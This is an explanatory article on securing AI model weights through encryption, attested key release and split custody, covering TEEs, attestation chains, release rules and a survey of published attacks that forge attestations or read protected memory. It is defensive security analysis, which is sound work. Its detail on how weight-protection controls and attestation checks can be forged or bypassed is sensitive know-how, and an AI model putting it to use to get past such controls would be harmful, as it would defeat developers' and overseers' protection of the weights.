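# Attested key release and split custody of the keys to AI model weights

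## Encrypted model weights and what it means to decrypt them alone

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it up. Training a large model is expensive, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who has those files unencrypted can run the model and alter it. A developer can therefore encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that prove what software they run, which is called attested key release. The developer can also use split custody, dividing the key, or the authority to use it, among several people or organisations. Together, the two arrangements are meant to ensure that nobody, including the company that trained the model, can decrypt the weights alone whenever they like.

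*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve more protection than an AI company's other secrets. They are the product of all the expensive work of developing a model, including computing time that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs two things to run the model. One is hardware, which is comparatively cheap, and the other is the architecture (the layout of the calculations), which the structure of the weights may reveal. A stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or usage rules.

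### Why running a model means decrypting it

Encrypting a stored file is routine, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists encryption in storage and in transit among the ordinary controls for a deployed model. Keeping the weights encrypted is harder when the model runs, because the processor multiplies the input through them, layer by layer, and must have their actual values to do so. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, therefore treats full decryption as a requirement.

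Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this in principle by letting a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer, but it is far too slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) through a model of 8 billion parameters on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. Without encryption, the job is about two trillion additions and multiplications, two per weight per token, which the same chip should finish in something like a hundredth of a second. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes for each generated token on the same model.

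Even these figures are too favorable, because they come from systems that hide the user's prompt rather than the weights. Fan and colleagues leave the weights in plain form on the server and treat them as public. Encrypting the weights too would mean multiplying ciphertext by ciphertext, which has substantially higher overhead according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Even with faster chips, someone would have to hold the secret key that decrypts the answers, and in the usual single-key scheme, that key would also decrypt the weights.

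Secure multi-party computation, which splits the calculation across several machines so that none has access to the whole, is closer in spirit to split custody. Researchers have run a 7-billion-parameter model this way. But the machines must exchange large volumes of data throughout, and as Fan and colleagues point out, the protection depends on their operators not colluding. So for now, the weights of a frontier model in commercial use will be unencrypted in some machine's memory while the model runs.

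### A terabyte behind 32 bytes

Developers who encrypt weights normally use two layers of keys, a method called envelope encryption. The data key, a short symmetric key (the same key encrypts and decrypts), encrypts the weights. The wrapping key encrypts the data key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses these terms; other suppliers call the two keys the "DEK" and "KEK".

Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure. The developer generates a data key on its own machine and uses it to encrypt the weights, preferably with AES-256. A central key service then encrypts, or wraps, the data key under a wrapping key that never leaves the service. The developer stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, which can be kept together, and should erase the unwrapped data key. To read the weights again, someone sends the wrapped data key to the service, gets it back unwrapped,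 and uses it to decrypt the weights.

Take a model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* is a real one, and its developer stores it in an 8-bit format, so each parameter takes one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte.

Encryption barely changes the size of the weights, so the ciphertext is also a terabyte. An AES-256 key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the weights are about 31 billion times larger than the key that protects them. The gap widens as models grow, because the key stays the same size. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its key would still be 32 bytes. (Moonshot published both models openly, so they serve here only for scale.) The size of the weights is also why there are two layers. Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request,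 so encrypting a terabyte through it would take about 15 million requests, while wrapping the data key takes one.

Encrypting the weights changes what a thief has to steal. RAND considers the large size of frontier weights an advantage for the defender, because copying terabytes is easier to notice and to throttle. One of its example designs lets researchers take no more than 400 kilobytes an hour out of the secure environment. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to remove, while the data key would take a third of a second. The thief would still need the ciphertext, but encryption is meant to let it be kept in ordinary cloud storage, where more people can reach it. Replacing the wrapping key after a leak doesn't stop someone who already has the data key and a copy of the encrypted files.

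### Four pieces of machinery

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the operating system and the machine's operator should be unable to read. The hardware enforces this and disables debugging tools that an operator could use to look inside. Large models run mostly on GPUs, so these need the same protection, and NVIDIA has built support for it into the H100 and later chips. The protection slows inference only slightly. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance, which is a vendor's best case, but TEEs would still be faster than homomorphic encryption even if the true figure were much lower.

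Isolation does little for someone far away who cannot tell whether it is switched on, so the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names remote attestation as a TEE's other main property. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that reports a measurement to a remote verifier. The measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE, so it changes if anyone changes the program. The verifier checks the signature against certificates that normally lead back to the hardware's maker, and the measurement against the values it expects. A valid attestation shows which program is running, but people have to decide beforehand whether that program is safe to trust with the weights.

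A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. It can hold the wrapping key, unwrap data keys on request, and require a quorum (at least k of n named holders) before it acts. RAND would like a version that holds the weights themselves, allows inference and fine-tuning, and has no means of outputting the weights, but it knew of no such device in 2024. Existing HSMs protect keys, so a key must still reach the machines that do the computing before the model can run.

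A key release service sends a key to a machine only if the machine's attestation satisfies a release rule, the written conditions for sending it. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model arrives at the customer's site fully encrypted, and the program in the TEE can read the weights only after the service verifies the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that access then depends on authorisation under the service's policy rather than on knowing the key. This is safer than passing keys around, but it gives whoever writes the policy great power over access to the weights.

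### Why exclude the developer

Most of these mechanisms are meant to protect a developer's model from other people. In NVIDIA's design, the model provider controls both the encrypted model and the keys, and the adversaries are the customer and whoever runs the computers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party is not trusted with. The platform operator and the enterprise customer are not trusted with the unencrypted weights, and the model provider is not trusted with the customer's infrastructure, data stores and logs. The document does not try to keep the provider from accessing its own model, and it has no reason to when the provider is a company selling software to banks.

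The first reason for going further is the risk from insiders. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply over how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said security is impossible unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. A person who can decrypt the weights alone is also a more attractive target for threats or bribes than one of five people who must all approve. RAND's highest security level includes personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

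Split custody also affects whether a developer can comply with legal demands. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, and use Anthropic's software whether or not the company agreed, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior defence official described the idea as forcing the company to adapt its model without any safeguards. Lawfare, a legal publication, raised the question of whether the Act lets the government compel a company to supply a product it does not currently make. The threat concerned use of the model, and perhaps of a retrained version, rather than access to keys. But retraining requires access to the weights, so a developer that needs outside custodians to decrypt them cannot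 carry out such an order alone, even one that most people would want obeyed.

RAND's 2024 report drew attention to isolating the keys to model weights. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. For SL4, RAND recommended that a TEE generate the key that encrypts the weights, be the only place that stores it, and run only audited, signed code whose sole output is the model's response. SL5 adds an irrecoverable key policy, under which losing the key means losing the data, with no other way to recover it. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time and that confidential computing, meaning work inside attested TEEs, was not production-ready on GPUs, though its experts overwhelmingly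 agreed that it was the right next step. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists confidential computing as something to implement.

RAND was writing about theft. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic went further, suggesting that the owner of a dangerous model might want its weights to be "not directly accessible even to the model owner itself" from the start of training. Their paper does not cover how to design such a system.

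### Decrypting alone

A party can decrypt alone if it can obtain the unencrypted weights, or the key to them, when it chooses and without another party's consent. Sending prompts to a model that runs in a TEE does not count, since the user receives answers but not weights. Breaking a contract or a law to get the weights does count, because the test is about ability. Decrypting also counts when an audit log records it, because others can learn of it from the log only after the party has the weights.

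Whether a party can decrypt the weights alone depends on whether "a party" means a person or a company. RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve any full copy of the weights, which is an obstacle for a rogue engineer. But the approvers may all work for the same company. If so, the company can still decrypt the weights alone whenever its management decides to.

There are five routes.

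1. Holding the key. A party with the data key needs only the ciphertext. The wrapping key plus the wrapped data key will do as well, and so will enough shares of a split key to rebuild it.
2. Changing the release rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts. The real administrator can do the same without hacking anything.
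3. Approving software that leaks the weights. If the release rule accepts a program that copies the weights out, the hardware will truthfully attest to that program and the service will send it the key. NVIDIA says plainly that its design gives no protection against a malicious software image from the model provider.
4. Forging an attestation or reading protected memory. A forgery lets an ordinary computer pass for a TEE. Physical tampering, or a side channel (a leak through timing, power use and the like), can get the weights out of a genuine one. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs lacked protection against physical attack, and NVIDIA's own threat model excludes both physical attack and side channels.
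5. Keeping an unencrypted copy. Unless training itself took place inside a TEE, the weights existed in the clear before anyone encrypted them, and somebody may still have them.

A developer can still access its model weights alone if even one route to them remains open. For example, it could hand its keys to custodians on three continents but keep last month's backup and get the weights from that.

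No version of the arrangement can prevent the key holders from decrypting the weights together. If decryption requires a quorum of three out of five, any three holders can do so, by design. The claim under test therefore concerns only whether a single party can decrypt the weights alone.

Several parties might be able to decrypt the weights alone. The developer made the weights and usually also writes the release rule and builds the approved software, so most routes to decryption are open to it at the start. The cloud operator houses the machines and often runs the key service too. The chip maker, or whoever else holds the signing keys behind the attestations, could in principle vouch for a TEE that does not exist. The operator of the key service may be able to use the keys it stores or override the rule it enforces. Each custodian holds a share or a right of approval, which may or may not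 be enough without the others. A government with power over any of these parties can also be counted as able to do whatever it can compel them to do, so three of five custodians who answer to the same authorities could amount to a single party.

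## How hardware proves what is running, and who can forge the proof

A key release service usually cannot inspect the machine that requests a key. It sends or withholds the key based on a signed message it receives over the network. Anyone who can produce a message that the service accepts, without having a properly protected machine, can therefore get the data key regardless of the developer's other precautions.

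### One attestation, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols, published a common vocabulary for these messages in 2023 as RFC 9334. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) follows it in a design for running AI models on attested machines. In this vocabulary, the machine is the attester, and the signed claims it sends are evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and passes the result to a relying party, which acts on it. Here the relying party is the key release service, which may also act as the verifier. The verifier needs an endorser, normally the chip maker, to vouch for the key that signed the evidence. It also needs a reference value provider to supply the measurements that approved software should produce.

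Suppose the approved workload runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts and blocks the host from accessing. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both provide this.

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's starting image as it loads, and stores the hash where neither the host nor the virtual machine should be able to rewrite it. AMD gives this job to a small security processor on the same chip, and Intel to a piece of signed firmware, the TDX module.
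2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. A report containing today's nonce cannot be a recording of last month's.
3. The program in the virtual machine generates a one-time key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. It hashes the public half together with the nonce and puts the result into a 64-byte field that both makers reserve for the program's own data.
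4. The hardware produces a signed report of the measurement, the firmware versions and that field. AMD's security processor signs with a key unique to the chip. On Intel machines, a separate Intel program on the host, the quoting enclave, does the signing, and a key unique to the machine vouches for the enclave's key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then the certificate for the signing key, then the certificate above that one, until it reaches a root certificate of which it already has a copy.
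6. It compares the measurement and the firmware versions with the reference values.
7. If the result satisfies the release rule, the service encrypts the data key to the one-time public key and sends it.

AMD also makes the signing key depend on the firmware version, so that a machine with old, buggy firmware cannot pass for an updated one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the derivation. Each chip has a secret 256-bit seed in its fuses, which we can call s₂₅₅. The chip hashes it over and over,

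sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ),

and hands firmware of version v only a value derived from sᵥ. Hashing runs one way, so version 5 can compute the keys of version 4 and below but not the key of version 6. All of this depends on nobody obtaining s₂₅₅, because every version's key follows from it.

The one-time key in step 3 matters because an attacker can divert a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption used for ordinary web connections. The research covered seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a client from verifying a legitimate server and then encrypting its data to a malicious one. Encrypting the data key to the public key in the report stops the simplest version of this attack,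 because a machine that merely relays another machine's report lacks the private key. This does not help once the attacker has broken into one genuine machine that the rule accepts, because that machine's report is valid and the attacker can read the private key from its memory.

### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

The processor's report does not cover the GPUs, where most of the computation with the weights happens. NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs attest, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process, largely from intercepted traffic between the driver and an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. As the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for that key. The chain has five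 certificates and ends at NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with signed lists of good values from another NVIDIA service.

Software links the processor's report to the GPU's. The GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the processor's measurement can cover both the driver and the program that checks the GPU. That program sends the GPU a nonce and checks the reply. The driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it to encrypt the traffic between them, because the host can tap the connection. The machine can then send the GPU's report and the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements together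 to NVIDIA's attestation service, which checks them before the machine receives any decryption keys.

The GPU's report proves very little if the processor's report is false. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged a TDX report and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed both checks while running the workload without a TEE.

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks in the connection between a genuine processor and a genuine GPU. The contents of commands are encrypted, but much of the bookkeeping data around them is not, and the timing of large transfers can reveal their size. Neither leak exposes the weights. However, programs ordinarily load weights into a GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming layer, and the researchers could not determine how well the system protects CUDA transfers because much of CUDA is closed source.

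Their setup also allowed only one confidential GPU, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A terabyte of weights would need thirteen such GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems extend the protection to as many as eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them.

### What the measurement leaves out

A launch measurement identifies the software loaded at the start but does not cover everything the host supplies afterwards. Shen and Qin cite an attack by Takekoshi and colleagues that used the tables in which a host describes its hardware to the virtual machine. The measurement excludes those tables, so a malicious host could use them to insert code into the guest's operating system without changing the hash.

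An administrator may not need an attack to get into a confidential virtual machine. Many clouds manage workloads with a system called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command shell inside the machine and act as its most privileged user. Their design therefore measures the AI application separately, sends keys only to it, and disables the functions that would copy the application's memory.

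A hash also does not reveal bugs, since finding a flaw in a program does not change its hash. It does not describe behaviour either, so to know that the program does not copy the weights out, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with the approved hash. Even careful review may not be enough. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, that an attacker could get data out by combining operations that are individually authorised. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

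### Accelerators other than NVIDIA's

As of early 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only AI accelerators with this kind of protection on the chip itself, according to elsiejang1's survey of public documentation in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a processor's TEE over an encrypted, authenticated link, but have no protected enclave of their own. Google's TPUs have secure boot and a built-in root of trust but no hardware memory encryption, and a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that they did not yet support confidential computing. Amazon can attest the software on a host before that host decrypts any weights, but its Trainium and Inferentia chips also lack memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's protection.

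Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium and TPUs as well as NVIDIA GPUs. On a TPU or Trainium chip, attestation would cover at most the host. The developer would have to trust everything else to the cloud operator, which also designed the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell also relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and check code, so a weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an NVIDIA chip.

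### The chip maker could vouch for a false machine

The chip maker holds the root key at the end of every certificate chain. It could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, use the root key to sign a certificate that attributes the new key to a genuine chip, and then use the new key to sign a report with whatever measurement the release rule requires. The forged report would pass all the verification steps above.

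A chip's maker could forge the proof without a copy of any real chip's key, though it may have one. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that the maker of a TEE knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative signing key, which it derives from a seed that its key service manages. The maker also signs the firmware that chips run, so it could sign a version that misreports measurements. If the developer uses all of NVIDIA's services, NVIDIA endorses the GPU, provides the reference values and verifies the result, which are three of the IETF's attestation roles.

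Either Intel or NVIDIA could fake a joint report from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU without the other's help. Intel could forge the processor's report and attach a GPU report from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did. NVIDIA could certify a fake GPU and put it in a server with a real Intel processor. The approved software would then send the weights to the fake GPU over an encrypted link.

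A chip maker that forged a proof to get the key would still need the encrypted weights, or a machine to which the approved software would bring them. Getting caught would also ruin its business, which depends on customers believing it would never do this. But it could still do it, so chip makers remain on the list of parties that might decrypt the weights alone. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the US government has authority over all three.

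### Forgeries by other people

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published a series of attacks on the processors that produce these reports.

| Attack | Chips attacked | What the attacker needs | Result | Signing key taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel 5th-generation Xeon; AMD Zen 5 | Physical access; under $1,000 of equipment | Forged Intel reports; secrets read from an AMD virtual machine | Intel yes, AMD no |
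| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD EPYC | Control of the host's software | Protected memory read and changed; forged reports | No |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software | Forged reports for any firmware version | Yes, with the seed behind it |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access; a $159 device; control of the host's software | Forged measurement on Intel TDX | No |
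| Mior (November 2026) | AMD Zen 5 | Control of the host's software and a device such as a graphics card | Protected memory read and changed; forged reports | No |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD EPYC | Control of the host's software | Secrets read from a virtual machine | No |

A signing key is the most useful thing for an attacker to steal, because whoever holds it can sign reports on any computer. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel signing key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, so a verifier that required the latest patches would still have accepted their forged reports. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX published the same month, had already extracted a signing key from a machine using the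 older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, also from 2025, extracted secrets from DDR4 servers with a device costing about $50.

TEE.fail works because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can match patterns. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption engine. The researchers did not extract AMD's signing key, although they recovered other keys from inside an AMD virtual machine. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks fall outside what SEV-SNP claims to resist. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a separate report of an attack through the motherboard.

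That answer is fair, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to exclude the operator of the machines. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. A developer that runs its own servers is also their operator and can open them whenever it likes.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues started a virtual machine of their own, replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and got a valid signed report. A key release service would have sent that machine the data key. TDX has a default mode and an optional stronger one (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The researchers showed that they could read a victim's memory only in the default mode, but they could forge the measurement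 in both. The attacker needs physical access for a few minutes to install a device, and can then do everything in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion among the ways to get that access.

The software-only attacks on AMD are harder to dismiss, because SEV-SNP's stated purpose is to resist a malicious host. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge reports. AMD fixed it, and some of the same researchers at ETH Zurich then found a separate flaw, Mior. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave them access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 chip. They also made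 a malicious virtual machine report a harmless one's measurement. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August but planned to give server makers the platform update only in December, so many machines probably still lack it.

Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key, which is much like a data key, from a test machine without forging any proof. The researchers had altered the machine to pause at the right moment, but they describe another technique that a real attacker could use instead.

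BadFuse may prove the most durable of these attacks. Shen and Qin extracted s₂₅₅, the seed at the top of AMD's hash chain, from Milan processors without touching the hardware. AMD said it saw no need to act because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That response seems too relaxed, because the seed is fixed in the chip and anyone who holds it can sign for any firmware version. Requiring recent firmware therefore does not help. The service would have to reject Milan processors or accept only specific ones it has other reasons to trust.

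None of the six attacks broke into an NVIDIA GPU, and TEE.fail shows why a forger may not have to.

### What a key release service can do about it

The obvious response is to accept reports only from known machines. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting lists of approved processors, or checks that a processor sits in a secure cloud data centre. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a simple version, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique chip ID, and the verifier checks that the ID in the attestation matches a certificate. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on TDX and SGX. It can stop even a forger with a stolen signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from, which the organisation has not certified.

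Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD's alternative signing key shows which cloud provider a report came from, though AMD appears to offer it only to cloud providers. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties the report to a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent, which the cloud provider certifies. This takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that might have its own flaws.

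Such lists of chip IDs stop a thief from using a tampered server outside the data centre, but they don't stop an attacker inside it, a case Sakurai explicitly leaves out of scope. A developer that owns the machines and certifies them itself can tamper with one that is already listed, so somebody else who can inspect the hardware should sign the list. The lists also don't constrain the chip maker, which could certify a new key under a listed ID. Sakurai considered certifying the signing keys instead of the chip IDs but rejected the idea because the keys change with every firmware update.

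Revocation limits the damage once someone has noticed the compromise. Reporting a compromised machine to the chip maker and waiting for it to act can be slow, so TEE Anchor lets the organisation revoke its own certificates immediately. A stolen key may never appear on the chip maker's or the organisation's revocation list if the forger keeps the theft secret.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have physical tamper protection for their compute cores and for the memory that holds unencrypted data. They also call for shielded racks and a two-person rule for unescorted access to secure areas. Commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks, and new hardware features take years to develop, so developers would have to press chip makers for them well in advance. In their draft, they aim to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. Until then, developers have to rely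 on guards, cameras and inspections for some of the protection that the chip was supposed to provide.

### Signatures, key transport and the December 2026 statement

Even perfect hardware would depend on the mathematics behind its signatures. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sign their reports with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. A service then typically uses RSA or an elliptic-curve key exchange to send the data key, while AES-256 encrypts the weights. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but AES-256 should remain secure. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements designed to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

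Replacing key transport encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures. Someone who records an encrypted data key today and copies the encrypted weights can decrypt both once the transport encryption is broken. Old recordings don't pose the same danger for signatures, because a forged signature is useful only while some verifier still accepts that kind of signature.

Signatures will be harder to change, however. A key release service can adopt ML-KEM through a software update, but NVIDIA's identity keys are burned into its GPUs. AMD might be able to derive a new type of signing key from the seeds in its existing chips. But the permanent code that starts each chip also checks the signature on the chip's firmware, and anyone who could forge that signature could load their own firmware and get the seed. A complete move to post-quantum attestation therefore probably requires new chips.

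The subject became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

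The statement does not establish whether ECDSA is broken, so an operator cannot tell from it whether the chips' signatures are affected. Nor does it show that anyone has forged an attestation this way. The sensible course is to move key transport to ML-KEM now, which doesn't require waiting for the chip makers, and to ask them when they will ship post-quantum signatures.

The two companies with the undisclosed methods are also AI developers, the kind of party that split custody is supposed to restrain. If the weaknesses extend to the signatures in attestation chips, either company might be able to forge a report without physical access to a server. Nothing made public so far indicates that they can.

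## How a key release service decides whether to hand over a key

A key release service decides whether to give an attested machine the key by using a release rule and reference values that people gave it earlier. Those people have a good deal of power over the weights, even if they never touch the machine.

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture (a detailed design for other companies to copy) that covers the whole process. The design, last updated in June 2026, is for companies that want to run a closed model on a customer's own computers. The conflict behind it, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, is that model providers protect their weights by selling access through their own clouds, while customers want to process their data on machines they control.

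### One release, from encryption to the first answer

The architecture has one version for ordinary confidential virtual machines and another for Kubernetes, where each workload gets a small confidential virtual machine of its own. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* traces a release on Kubernetes in twelve steps, which come down to seven:

1. The model provider builds and signs the program that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes the release rule.
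2. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator, who runs the servers, register the reference values. These cover the guest operating system, the program, the GPU's state and the policy on what the virtual machine may do.
3. The platform operator prepares the servers, and Kubernetes starts the program inside a confidential virtual machine.
4. Software in the virtual machine asks the key broker, the part of the service that hands out keys, for the model's key.
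5. That software gets a fresh nonce and collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the program.
6. The broker has an attestation service check the evidence against the certificates and the reference values, and then applies the release rule.
7. If everything passes, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

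NVIDIA says only that the key travels over a secure channel. The *kbs attestation protocol* specifies that Trustee, the open-source broker in NVIDIA's design, encrypts the secret to the one-time public key that the TEE sent with its evidence. The machine can then request more secrets for a limited time without attesting again, so an attacker who breaks into it just after it passes attestation can also request secrets until the session ends.

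NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists requests that the system must reject before anyone relies on it, including a request from a modified guest image, one from a machine whose GPU is not in confidential mode, and one with expired certificate data. The system must also block administrators from opening a command shell in the workload, which closes the Kubernetes loophole that Schambach and colleagues described.

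### Who says which machines are good

NVIDIA's documents differ on who controls the reference values. In the twelve-step trace, the software supplier and the platform operator register them. *Trust & Threat Model* says a "key-release authority" owns them. In *Primary Roles*, the model provider runs the verifier, the reference-value service and the key release service, or contracts someone else to run them.

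These accounts are compatible if the platform operator submits values and the provider or its delegate approves them. The approval has to involve a real review, because an operator that could register a value without one could approve a program that copies out the weights.

Registration also happens often. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* notes that after a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server, someone must record and approve the new measurement before production keys become available again. Every security patch therefore needs a new reference value, so someone will always have permission to add one.

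NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a commercial version of the architecture that uses two products from the security company Fortanix. One verifies attestations and issues a certificate to each machine that passes, and the other releases keys. According to Fortanix's *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application*, the customer downloads the attestation service's root certificate from its own account and sends it to the model owner, who loads it into the key service so that the service can check machines' certificates against it. A dishonest customer could instead send a root certificate it had created itself and then certify any machine it liked, so the model owner should confirm with Fortanix that the certificate is genuine.

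### A release rule tested on two requests

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a feature called Secure Key Release that uses rules to decide whether to release a key. An attestation service first checks the hardware's report and turns it into a signed token, a list of named claims about the machine. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* defines how a rule tests those claims. At the top level, a rule has an `anyOf` list of authorities, the attestation services whose tokens it accepts. Each authority has a list of conditions, headed `allOf` if every condition must hold or `anyOf` if one is enough. Each condition specifies a claim and the value it must equal.

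The following rule would suit a model that runs on AMD processors. In a real rule, the authority would be the attestation service's web address, and the measurement would be a full 384-bit hash.

```
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "authority": "ATTESTATION-SERVICE-1",
      "allOf": [
        { "claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement",
          "equals": "7c41...e9" },
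        { "claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable",
          "equals": false },
        { "claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type",
          "equals": "sevsnpvm" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose two virtual machines request the key. Both start from the approved image on genuine AMD hardware, but the second runs in debug mode, which lets the host inspect its memory.

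| What the rule tests | Required value | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | ATTESTATION-SERVICE-1 | ATTESTATION-SERVICE-1 | ATTESTATION-SERVICE-1 |
| Launch measurement | 7c41...e9 | 7c41...e9 | 7c41...e9 |
| Debuggable | false | false | **true** |
| Attestation type | sevsnpvm | sevsnpvm | sevsnpvm |
| Outcome | | Key released | Refused |

The second machine fails one condition, so `allOf` fails, and the rule lists no other authority that could approve the release. A token without the debug claim would fail too, because Azure treats a missing claim as an unmet condition. If the rule left out the debug condition, the second machine would get the key because it has the right measurement.

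The first machine's Azure account must also have permission to perform the release operation. Azure's key vault then reads the machine's public RSA key from the token. RSA can encrypt only short messages, so the vault encrypts the released key with a temporary AES key and encrypts that AES key with the machine's RSA key. According to Microsoft, a token is valid for eight hours, so the vault can release a key based on a check of the machine made up to eight hours earlier.

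Microsoft's sample rule is much weaker than the one above. It requires only a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor and a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. Neither condition identifies the program, so any such machine with the release permission could get the key, including one whose administrator logs in and reads the key from memory. Whoever writes a rule for valuable weights should also make sure that the measured software checks everything that loads after it.

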